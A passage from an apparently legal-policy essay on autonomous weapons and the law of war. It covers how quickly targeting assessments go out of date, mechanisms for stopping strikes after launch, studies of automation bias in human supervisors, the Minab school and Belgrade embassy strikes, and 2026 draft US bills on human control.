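Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, identifies more general obstacles to programming the laws of war. The rules differ in kind, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about a situation as a whole. Heller replies that people also struggle with proportionality, and that some cases are easy. If the target is a leader as important as Osama bin Laden, only massive civilian harm would be excessive. But people would have settled the value of that target before launch, so the machine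 would only apply their judgment.

Under the remaining option, the weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This amounts to setting Schmitt and Thurnher's ceiling on civilian harm at zero. The technology can be simpler because the machine does not have to compare lives with military advantage. Sari warns that this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, especially if it also had to avoid damaging civilian objects. Farm buildings, power lines and parked cars are common even where there are few people. An enemy could also protect a radar by parking a bus beside it, although using civilians as a shield is unlawful.

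Of the three, withdrawal is the most defensible for a weapon that nobody can contact, provided its sensors can reliably detect civilians. The anti-radar munition in the example fails this condition because it detects only radio emissions.

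## How quickly an advance assessment goes out of date

Because the anti-radar munition cannot detect civilians, anything the commander knows about the people in its search area comes from earlier observation. All four positions, including Sari's, leave some judgment for people to make in advance. Whether that judgment still holds when the munition strikes depends on what it is about. A finding that a type of radar is military may hold for a whole war, while a count of the people at a crossroads can be wrong within minutes.

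### Which parts of the assessment last

*Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2015) divides a targeting operation into five elements: the target, the weapon, the execution of the attack, the incidental harm and the location. The operation has to comply with the law on all five, so an advance assessment is out of date as soon as any part of it is. The table divides the assessment slightly differently, to separate the parts that go out of date at different speeds.

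| Part of the assessment | Earliest moment a person can judge it | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the weapon | Legal review, for the conditions the reviewers tested | New software or sensors, enemy decoys or jamming, terrain or weather outside the tests |
| Legal status of the target category | Standing approval, if the category is military by nature | Civilians or friendly forces starting to use the same equipment |
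| Status of the particular object | When someone or something locates it: weeks ahead for a known building, 09:40 for the radar in the example | Capture or a change of use |
| Civilian presence | Mission planning for the usual pattern; just before the strike for the people actually there | A market, an evacuation, families fleeing from fighting elsewhere |
| Military advantage | Mission planning, once the commander knows what the strike is for | A ceasefire, or the end of the operation that the strike supports |
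| Available alternatives | Mission approval, when the commander knows which weapons, aircraft and targets are available | A drone or aircraft becoming free, or the discovery of an equally useful target with fewer people nearby |

The assessment of the weapon's reliability usually stays valid longest, but it can go out of date while the munition sits unchanged in storage. If the enemy starts to place decoys that imitate the radar's signal, the error rate from the legal review no longer applies.

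A military radar's status seldom changes, but a building's status can change several times in a war. Norway's military manual, *Manual i krigens folkerett* (2013), notes that attackers need much more information about an object that is military because of its location, purpose or use than about one that is obviously military.

Civilian presence changes fastest, though some information about it stays useful for longer. Denmark's military manual lists the choice of hour and day among the precautions that can reduce civilian harm, which works because people have routines. A survey made at 09:00 last Tuesday may describe 09:00 this Tuesday better than one made at midnight the night before. But the older survey only helps while people keep to their routines, which fighting tends to disrupt. Waiting can also raise the danger to civilians. The Danish manual mentions attacking an empty building before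 the enemy fills it with ammunition.

The military advantage of an attack can disappear without any visible change in the search area. If headquarters cancels the air raid that the radar threatened, a drone flying over the area can't detect the cancellation, so headquarters has to tell the crew. Keeping an assessment current therefore requires communication within the attacking force as well as reconnaissance.

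The choice among alternatives often depends on where civilians are, and it then goes out of date as fast as the information about them. In one Danish example, an enemy division is advancing along a mountain road with three bridges. Families live in mill houses beside two of them, and the third has only a parked civilian truck on it. Destroying any of the three would stop the division equally well, so the only lawful attack is on the bridge with the truck. If the families left and a column of refugees stopped on the third bridge, a planner who had chosen that bridge the evening before would have chosen the wrong one.

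### What military manuals require

Military manuals tie the timing of the check on a target to the attack, not to a fixed number of hours. According to Sari, the British manual requires forces to review target lists constantly in light of new information and changing circumstances. Its example is an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the formation using it has deployed elsewhere. Sari adds that the Danish and Norwegian manuals do not accept a target's place on an approved list as verification, and that they require sufficiently current intelligence behind the listing and continual reassessment until the attack.

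Other manuals have similar rules. France calls for the information in a target folder to be recent, and requires positive identification during the analysis of the target and again before any engagement. The first feasible precaution listed in the US manual is to review whether the information about a potential target is accurate and reliable. Under an expert manual on air and missile warfare, attackers should also allow for enemy disinformation, which can make even a recent report unreliable.

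The Norwegian manual is most specific about attacks on people. Once a force has identified and located someone, it should keep the information current until the attack. If the person goes out of sight, or if there is doubt about where they are, the force must identify them again. The manual calls continuous visual contact the best method but says the law does not require it. An attacker may therefore rely on some information that has aged, but may not ignore a break in tracking. Similarly, the anti-radar munition aborts its attack if the target's emission stops.

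Norway also judges commanders by the information that was, or should have been, available to them. A commander who never saw a warning in another unit's files may still have failed in the duty if a feasible check would have revealed it.

The Danish manual applies its verification requirements to every attack, whether planned beforehand or conducted in self-defense. Planners may weigh the expected civilian harm of a coherent, time-limited operation as a whole, and may update their estimate as damage reports come in. They may not weigh the harm of continuous operations under an ongoing plan as a whole. A standing approval for a month of radar strikes looks more like an ongoing plan than a time-limited operation, so under the Danish rule a single proportionality assessment could not cover all the strikes.

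These manuals bind the forces that issue them and are evidence of how states read the law, but they don't settle its meaning for everyone. They were also written with known objects in mind, such as those on a target list, whereas a target profile describes a type of object. Even so, if forces must recheck a named building that analysts have studied for weeks, it is hard to see why they could skip the check for an area where nobody has examined any particular object. For a distinctive military radar, most of the checking would concern its surroundings.

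### A calculation for the loitering munition

A simple formula shows how the age of an assessment and the size of the search area combine:

P = 1 − exp(−r × A × t)

P is the chance that at least one relevant change has occurred since a person last looked. A is the search area in square kilometers, t is the number of hours since that look, and r is the number of relevant changes per square kilometer per hour. A change is relevant if it would alter the legal assessment, such as a displaced family moving into an empty farmhouse. The term exp(−r × A × t) is the chance that nothing relevant has changed, assuming changes occur independently and at a constant average rate.

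Suppose that r is 0.005, an invented figure. The example's 20 square kilometers would then have an average of 0.1 changes an hour, or one every ten hours. Two hours pass between the approval at 06:00 and the launch at 08:00, so the expected number of changes is 0.005 × 20 × 2 = 0.2. The probability of at least one change is 1 − exp(−0.2) = 0.18, or 18%. The table gives the results for this and other plans.

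| Plan | Area (km²) | Hours since the last look | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at 06:00, at the moment of launch | 20 | 2 | 18% |
| Approval at 06:00, no later check, at the end of the search | 20 | 4.5 | 36% |
| Fresh check at launch, at the end of the search | 20 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Fresh check every half hour | 20 | 0.5 at most | 5% at most |
| Smaller area and a fresh check at launch, at the end of the search | 5 | 2.5 | 6% |
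| Approval a week ahead, at the moment of launch | 20 | 168 | Over 99.99% |

A check at launch cuts the chance that the assessment is out of date by the end of the search from 36% to 22%. Checks every half hour cap it at 5%, but they are useful only if the person who spots a change can still stop the strike. The chance that something changes during the 2.5-hour search is still 22%, but the supervisor finds out within half an hour.

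The formula multiplies area by time, so a commander who doubles the search time must halve the area to keep P from rising. Searching 20 square kilometers for one hour gives the same P as searching 5 square kilometers for four hours, just under 10%. This is why the ICRC wants to limit both area and time. A user who cannot supervise a munition because it has no data link can reduce the search area instead. Cutting the area to 5 square kilometers and checking at launch brings P down to 6%, nearly as low as half-hourly checks over the full area, but the munition will probably find fewer radars.

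If approval comes a week before launch, an average of about 17 relevant changes will have occurred in the area by then. The approval may still be right about the radar type and the munition, but it is almost no guide to where civilians will be that morning.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, recommend combining three kinds of control. Limits on the weapon's operation reduce A and t in the formula. Controlling the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out of the area, reduces r. Supervision by a person who can intervene resets t to zero at each check.

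### What the calculation leaves out

The rate, r, is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has measured it for a real search area, and it would vary greatly from place to place. At a rate of 0.0001, which might suit a stretch of sea far from shipping routes, P for the 06:00 approval would reach only 0.9% by 10:30. At 0.1, which might suit a busy town, P would be above 99% by the end of the search even with a check at launch. A commander who knows only that an assessment is four hours old therefore knows very little about whether it still holds.

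Real changes also happen at varying rates, and they can be linked. Shops open and schools finish at known times, so planners can foresee some changes and allow for them. Other changes come in clusters. When shelling starts in one village, hundreds of families may take to the roads within an hour, and an estimate that treated each departure as a separate, random event would be far too low. Some changes also reverse, as when a crowd gathers and then goes home.

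P covers changes anywhere in the search area, but the munition strikes only one place, so P is not the chance of an unlawful strike or of a civilian death. If no one checks after 06:00, the chance of a relevant change within 100 meters of a given point by 10:30 is only about 0.07%. That figure applies to the area around the strike only if the radar's position is unrelated to where people go, which is doubtful because mobile radars and displaced families may use the same roads.

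The legal view one takes determines which of the two figures matters more. The ICRC requires the supervising person to justify every possible strike, so a change matters wherever a radar could stand. Someone who asks only whether the decision to launch was reasonable could give more weight to the smaller figure. Neither figure accounts for the severity of a change, so one family in a farmhouse counts the same as 300 people in a school.

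IHL sets no numerical threshold, so no value of P makes a launch lawful or unlawful. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty for attackers, arguing that it does not reflect how armed forces make targeting decisions. Sari similarly thinks the required certainty varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A commander might reasonably accept a P of 22% if the likely change is one more truck on a road, but refuse 5% if it is a school opening for the day. The formula is more useful for comparing plans than for approving one.

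### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Erfan (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, though other counts are higher. Just Security, an online forum for legal analysis, reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to outdated intelligence.

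The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, and its site had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the building from the base had gone up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The target information had therefore been wrong for roughly a decade or more. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field, according to a Chinese summary of US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

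In 2019 a US intelligence analyst recorded the changes, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the disconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found. By the day of the strike, the correct information was more than six years old and had not reached the people who needed it.

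Accounts of the software's role differ. According to a report relayed by 凤凰网, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying flaws in it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that a target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software or different stages of the work. In both, the staff had a tool that was supposed to deal with old data, but nobody checked the data.

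Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains why a human reviewer might have missed the error. A reviewer who had only the old information and did not compare current satellite photographs with earlier ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. More reviewers would not have helped if they had all read the same file.

The official findings remained secret for months after an independent investigation delivered them to Central Command in April, as reported by KEYT, a California television station. An official blamed the delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a 13 July demand from Congress for publication. In mid-October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until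 After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the document until after 3 November at the earliest. Public information about the causes of the strike therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials, and the full report could change it.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The public evidence considerably supports that argument, because satellite images of the changes had existed for years and the building was a fixed object that analysts could study before the war. The Pentagon could reply that its staff had too many targets to review at once. According to The Decoder, an AI model inside Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But if we assume, for illustration, that comparing old and new images takes half an hour per target, 50 analysts could check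 1,000 targets in ten hours. That seems feasible for strikes prepared in advance, but less so for targets that appear during the fighting.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In an earlier case, on 7 May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. US officials told China that June that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, about 300 meters away. Intelligence officers had incorrectly worked out the agency's location from a street address. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old site, which it had left in 1996.

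In this case, outdated data made the check ineffective, though it did not cause the original error. Reviewers who compared the target's coordinates with a list of protected places would have found no conflict, because the list was three years out of date. A military force may therefore gain nothing by repeating a check if each reviewer consults the same outdated record.

### What these strikes can show about autonomous weapons

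Neither strike involved an autonomous weapon. People selected the targets, and the weapons went where they were sent. In the Minab strike, AI may have helped suggest targets, but published accounts do not establish that it suggested the school. Neither case is evidence of how often a munition mistakes one radar for another, or of whether a machine would verify targets better than a person.

The age of an approval can be misleading, because t in the formula has to run from the time of the observation, not from when a commander reads about it. Suppose the approval at 06:00 relied on a satellite image from 18:00 the previous evening. By 10:30 the information would be 16.5 hours old, and P would be 81% instead of the 36% obtained by counting from 06:00. An officer who confirmed the approval at 08:00 without newer information would not reduce that figure. The ICRC's judgment at activation and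 a last-minute human approval can both have this problem, unless the person making the judgment has newer information.

They also weaken the assumption that choosing a specific object is always safer than choosing a category. The planners at Minab had one fixed site to study, yet their information about it was further out of date than a survey of the munition's search area is likely to be. Unlike a missile flying to stored coordinates, the munition strikes only if something is emitting the right signal at that moment. It would probably not have struck the school, which had no air-defense radar. But if a radar had been operating next door, the munition would have attacked the radar without detecting the children.

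## What a person can still do after launch

The anti-radar munition cannot detect people beside a radar, but a drone or a patrol might see them while the munition is still searching. Suppose the commander receives a report at 09:00 that displaced families have stopped in one corner of the search area. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm is excessive. With a data link, the commander can recall the munition, or stop the search in that corner and let it continue elsewhere. Without one, the commander can do neither, and the munition will keep searching until 10:30.

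The dispute about when an attack begins matters little here. Even if this attack begins only when the munition selects a radar at 09:40, the commander can cancel it at 09:00, because an attack does not have to have begun for a commander to cancel it.

### To whom a change must become apparent

The clause on cancellation does not specify who has to notice the problem. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel arises only when someone who can stop the attack learns of the change. On a broad reading, it arises when anyone in the attacking force learns of it, so the force would breach the duty if an analyst saw the families at 09:00 and told nobody. The broad reading fits state responsibility, because a state acts through all its forces, but it would be harsh on a commander who never received the report. Norway's test of what a commander knew or should have known suggests a reading between the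 two, under which a commander can't avoid the duty by failing to check for changes.

States disagree about whether a machine can be relied on to notice when an attack must be cancelled. According to SIPRI, a number of states interpret the duty to cancel as requiring a person to be involved in real time while the weapon applies force. Germany has argued that people do not need to exercise physical control at all times if they have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and lawfully. It has also argued that a weapon may deactivate itself.

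Supporters of real-time involvement can cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which says that long-range attackers may not see the target directly and that "even greater caution is required" in such cases. This supports their view only modestly, because an attacker could also be cautious by choosing an emptier area or a shorter search. Germany's reading is limited in practice because a munition can respond only to changes its sensors register, and the one in the example would never register the families.

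### Whether a commander without a link can breach the duty

The usual defense of a commander who cannot communicate with the munition is that the law does not require the impossible, and that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. The ICRC reads the duty to cancel an attack as applying only where cancelling is feasible, which supports this defense, although the treaty's clause does not contain the word "feasible".

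An attacker who launches a weapon without a communication link has made it impossible to call off the attack. If the lack of a link were a complete excuse, armed forces could avoid the duty to cancel or suspend an attack by using weapons that nobody can recall.

It makes more sense to look for the breach at 08:00, when the crew launched the munition, than at 09:00, when nobody could intervene. The question is then whether the commander took all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon. As the ICRC argues, those precautions can include choosing a weapon that lets a person intervene, even when both options are autonomous.

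A commander can have good reasons to choose a munition without a link. Radio transmissions can reveal the operator's position, and an enemy may jam the link or try to take control of it. The version with a link may be out of stock. In an area without civilians, a link would prevent little or no civilian harm. Some experts at a SIPRI workshop accepted that a weapon that allows no human intervention can be lawful in limited circumstances. They regarded fail-safes as features that a commander weighs when choosing a weapon, not as precautions that designers are legally required to take.

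Others at the workshop argued that states developing these weapons must preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack. They worry that, because feasibility depends on what a force owns, a force that never buys munitions with links will never have one available at 08:00, and its commanders could always say that they had no alternative. Still, Article 57(2) regulates attacks, and only a broad reading of "constant care" would extend the article to procurement. The weapon's legal review offers a more direct solution, because reviewers could restrict a munition without a link to places where a supervisor would rarely need to stop an attack.

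A link that is likely to fail is also a weak precaution. Afina's *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* summarizes consultations that the UN's disarmament research institute held with officials and scholars in four regions in 2024 and 2025. Participants suggested that before an attack, planners gather intelligence on the risk of jamming. If that intelligence shows the enemy jams the whole search area every morning, the commander should judge the launch as though the munition had no link.

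Even if the commander can't reach the munition at 09:00, the crew can hold any further launches, and the force may be able to warn the families by radio or through people on the ground. The duty to keep gathering information therefore still has a purpose then.

### Five ways to stop a strike

Under a live veto, the munition strikes unless the supervisor stops it, whereas live approval requires someone to agree before it strikes. The table compares the veto with four mechanisms that rely less, or not at all, on a person acting in time.

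| Mechanism | What it catches | What it misses | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live veto | Any change the supervisor learns about in time to act | Changes nobody reports, and everything after the link fails | Staff to watch, and a link that may reveal their position |
| Approval that expires unless renewed | Changes that staff know about at each renewal, and loss of contact | Changes between renewals | Lost strikes when a renewal is late or cannot get through |
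| Automatic withdrawal when the link is lost | The loss of supervision itself | Changes the supervisor overlooks while the link works | The enemy can drive the munition away by jamming it |
| Preset abort conditions | Changes that planners foresaw and the sensors can detect | Unforeseen changes, and those the sensors cannot detect | False aborts, and an enemy who learns to trigger them |
| Self-neutralization after a set time | A weapon still active after its mission should have ended | Every change before the time runs out | A shorter search and the loss of unused munitions |

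The differences are clearest when communications fail. Suppose the supervisor checks the area at 09:00, the enemy starts jamming at 09:10, and a radar switches on at 09:40. If the supervisor has only a veto, the munition strikes on a judgment that is 40 minutes old. If approval must be renewed every half hour, the 09:00 renewal expires at 09:30 and the munition does not strike. A munition that withdraws when it loses the link leaves at 09:10. Preset abort conditions still work, but they prevent the strike only if the munition detects one of them. A timer set for 10:30 does not prevent the strike.

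If the radar had switched on at 09:20, the munition with the expiring approval would have struck it based on a judgment made 20 minutes earlier. The renewal interval therefore sets the maximum age of the judgment. A shorter interval keeps the judgment more current, but gives staff less time to examine new reports and makes it easier for brief jamming to disrupt the mission.

Automatic withdrawal has a precedent in a 1907 convention on submarine mines, which the ICRC cites. Parts of the convention require mines to become harmless when their user loses control of them, within an hour at most for unanchored mines. The drafters thus accepted that a weapon could keep working for a short time after control ended. A modern weapon could similarly continue for two minutes without contact before withdrawing, so that a weak signal or a hill in the way would not end the mission.

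Abort conditions are easiest to implement when they depend on something the weapon already measures. The Harpy's rule of breaking off when a radar stops emitting needs no extra sensor. A geofence, a boundary outside which the weapon may not strike, needs only reliable navigation. Participants in the consultations that Afina describes suggested geofencing, as well as fail-safes built in during design to support the duty to cancel. Planners can also program the munition for changes they foresee, though not for an unexpected crowd. If a market opens at 09:00 on Tuesdays, they can exclude the streets around it from that time.

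At SIPRI's workshop, most if not all participants agreed that programming a weapon to recognize doubt should add a fail-safe, not replace human evaluation. Sari would go further and let a machine's confidence threshold satisfy the legal presumption of civilian status. For the anti-radar munition, both views lead to much the same design, because its confidence in a signal match gives no information about the people nearby.

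Self-neutralization mainly protects people after the mission. The ICRC also wants a backup that deactivates the weapon if this mechanism fails. States accepted such a combination in the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, which exempts certain weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, each submunition has both self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

Calling off a strike can also be dangerous. A loitering munition carries a warhead and has to come down before its fuel runs out or when it does. If the crew can't recover it, the planners need to choose a place in advance where it can crash or explode safely. Otherwise, canceling a strike on a radar could cause the munition to crash in a village.

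### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, pilots of small attack drones routinely lose the radio link to them because both armies jam the signal. The signal is often weakest near the target, where the drone flies low and may be close to enemy jammers. Developers have therefore added software for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone can fly the remaining distance without the pilot. Manufacturers and officials say this greatly increases the share of drones that hit their targets, but they often don't publish the conditions behind their figures.

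This software does not by itself make the drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the specific vehicle, usually just before impact. The pilot can no longer cancel the strike during the final approach, so someone who runs up to the vehicle in those seconds is in much the same position as someone who walks into the path of a shell.

Jamming also creates pressure to let drones find their own targets. A drone that can only follow a vehicle chosen by its pilot is useless if the link fails before the pilot has found one. A drone that can find a vehicle itself would still work, but it is an autonomous weapon, and the person who launched it may have judged only the type of vehicle and the area. An automatic withdrawal rule would prevent this, but a force that loses many of its drones to jamming has a strong reason not to adopt one.

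Still, jamming doesn't always make human control impracticable. Both armies also fly drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. The cable can snag and limits range and maneuver, so it would not suit a munition that circles over 20 square kilometers for hours. But where a cable would work, a commander would find it harder to argue that jamming left no feasible way to keep a person in contact with the weapon.

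### Whether supervisors add judgment

A working link is useful only if the person at the other end exercises judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. The crews were present but had little time and little independent information to correct the machine.

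Psychologists call this kind of overreliance automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Recent experiments with military personnel have found less automation bias than the Patriot cases might suggest.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

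In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also responded to evidence of reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested.

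Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they give a total of 516 for the cadets. That is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice, whether or not it contradicted them: 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, gives about 524. The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which participants were already right and had nothing to change.

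The experiment resembles live approval more than a veto. Participants answered before they saw the advice, whereas a supervisor with a veto sees a target that the machine has already selected. The experiment also could not test the errors that would defeat a veto, which are errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raises no alarm. Asking supervisors to identify the object themselves before they see the machine's match might reproduce some of the protection the cadets had, but it would take several seconds.

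*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, tested soldiers' willingness to approve strikes. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a realistic replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were averse to the AI's advice, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. In this account, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

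These results count against the claim that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer suggests. They do not show that soldiers make the right decision, since a person can be more reluctant to trust a machine and still approve an unlawful strike. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants who know that researchers are watching may take more care than a crew tired from making many decisions in one night.

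Accounts differ on how long operators spent reviewing suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. A passage from the study, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, cites reports that operators approved some suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the way the system was used to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If they are right, the important decision came earlier, when commanders set the threshold, and a more attentive operator could have changed little.

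*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes two experiments in which participants identified threats and then received random feedback from a robot. The feedback reduced their accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than after identifying someone as an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to make them spare an enemy than attack a civilian.

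The Australian Army Research Centre reports from simulations of decisions about lethal force that people may also have the opposite problem and give an AI tool's information no weight. Such a supervisor is no better a safeguard than one who always agrees with the tool.

Reliable weapons may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that people make more errors of overreliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen the munition identify 200 radars correctly has little reason to study the next match closely. But that match may be beside a school, and the operator can't learn this from the munition's record of identifying radars.

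Time pressure has no simple effect either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that people who had to hurry relied more on automation in some earlier experiments and less in others, so a rushed supervisor won't necessarily agree with the machine. It is more certain that a person with 10 seconds can't look for information that isn't already on the screen.

The screen can also leave out alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) describes systems that filter out competing hypotheses and present a single "best" target, so the commander only approves the option shown. More skepticism would not solve this, because the commander doesn't know what the system has removed. An operator supervising the munition could have the same difficulty if the display showed a 96% signal match but not a second, weaker emission from a nearby civilian airport.

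### A rushed late check or a careful early one

This evidence is a problem for both sides of the dispute about timing. At 06:00 in the example, the commander has maps, a legal adviser and perhaps an hour to think, but does not know who will be near the radar at 09:40. The operator at 09:40 could see who is there, but may have less than a minute to respond. If the radar transmits for 60 seconds and the munition needs 25 seconds to dive, the operator has 35 seconds to look at the picture, decide and send a command.

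Lieblich and Benvenisti can accept that many late checks are nominal. They require someone to exercise discretion, so on their view a check without real judgment leaves the attack unlawful. The evidence that checks are often nominal does not show that human judgment is unnecessary, but it does make their requirement much harder to meet, because an attacker would need good images, enough operators and targets that stay put for long enough. Moyes insists that the operator understand the situation, which would require the same things in practice.

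The evidence also does not justify relying on planners alone. Planners at 06:00, however careful, could not have known where the families would stop at 09:00. The Israeli personnel hesitated more over the AI's advice when civilians were at greater risk, which is how someone making a late check needs to respond.

The operator could make better use of the 35 seconds if asked a narrower question. Planners could decide beforehand how much harm would be excessive at different places in the search area, and the operator would check only whether the scene matched the planners' assumptions. If they had assumed an empty farmyard and the picture showed a bus, the operator would stop the strike. This would satisfy Schmitt and Thurnher, who would let people set limits on harm in advance. It would satisfy Lieblich and Benvenisti only if the operator could also refuse for a reason that nobody had listed.

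Reviews during the search would give staff more time to think. Participants in consultations reported by Afina suggested that forces keep reviewing their original legal assessment and the target's status and value after launch. If the approval expired every half hour, staff could spend 09:00 to 09:30 comparing new drone pictures with the 06:00 map. Their judgment would be only ten minutes old when the radar switched on at 09:40, although they still would not have known which radar would switch on.

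## What draft laws and treaty texts say about timing

No law in force makes an approval expire after a fixed period. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several laws on human control of autonomous weapons, and the GGE worked on elements of a possible international instrument. These texts mostly specify who is responsible and what the weapon must allow people to do, with little about when the supervising person must make the legal judgment.

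The main American text is the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense authorization bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's rules on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and take substantial portions from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S.4682). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S.4697) four days after Kelly's bill, and Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* dates from July. Senator Elissa Slotkin has a separate proposal (S.4113).

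Suppose a commander gives a month-long standing approval for strikes on one type of radar across a region. On the 25th day, a crew launches an anti-radar munition without anyone making a further legal assessment. The table shows whether each text specifies when the judgment must be made, and whether the commander's approval would satisfy that text.

| Text | Operative words | Does it fix the moment of judgment? | Would the standing approval be enough? |
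|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text, June | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No | Possibly, if operators can also supervise the weapon |
| Kelly's bill | Supervision "during mission execution when appropriate given system design" | No, though it places supervision during the mission | Possibly, because people must be able to intervene but need not make a new assessment |
| Schiff's bill | A commander accountable "for each engagement or class of engagements" | No, though the weapon must have limits on time, area and targets | Probably, if it sets those limits |
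| Beyer's bill | "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop"; a person "verifies any target" | Not for approval; arguably yes for verification | Not in the first five years, if "any target" means the individual object |
| GGE chair's draft, 5 June | "assessment of legal obligations by a human" | No, these words settle who assesses but not when | Only on a loose reading |

These answers concern each text's own rules on human judgment. The Kelly and Schiff bills also require compliance with the law of armed conflict. An approval could therefore meet every other requirement of either bill and still lead to an unlawful strike if nobody considered the civilians near the radar that day.

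### Supervision as an ability

The committee's text would write into law the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy. It would also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability to exercise "informed human agency", which includes being able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system".

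If the munition has a working data link and a trained operator, its users can stop it. But being able to intervene is not the same as making a judgment, and the bill does not explicitly require anyone to reassess the strike at 09:40. This is closer to a power to veto the strike while it is under way than to a requirement that someone approve it at that point.

The bill would require the Pentagon to provide the ability to supervise only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". The second condition is nearly circular for a munition without a communications link, because its designers could argue that supervision is inappropriate for a weapon they built to work alone. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify such a weapon before it entered service and could reject that argument, but the bill gives the director no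 standard for deciding when supervision is appropriate.

The Arms Control Association describes the committee's version in firmer terms, saying it requires systems to allow supervision and include ways to intervene or terminate. If the final wording drops Kelly's conditions, a munition without a communications link would be much harder to approve.

None of the three bills defines supervision. Kelly's bill comes closest to describing it, requiring enough information about the weapon's "status and decision logic" for operators to oversee it. Schiff's bill requires real-time or near-real-time feedback on the weapon's status and the quality of its data, which would help an operator notice a weak signal match. An operator could have all this information and still not know that a family had stopped beside the radar. To judge civilian harm, a supervisor needs current information about the surroundings,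 and neither bill expressly requires the weapon to provide it.

### Approving a class of engagements

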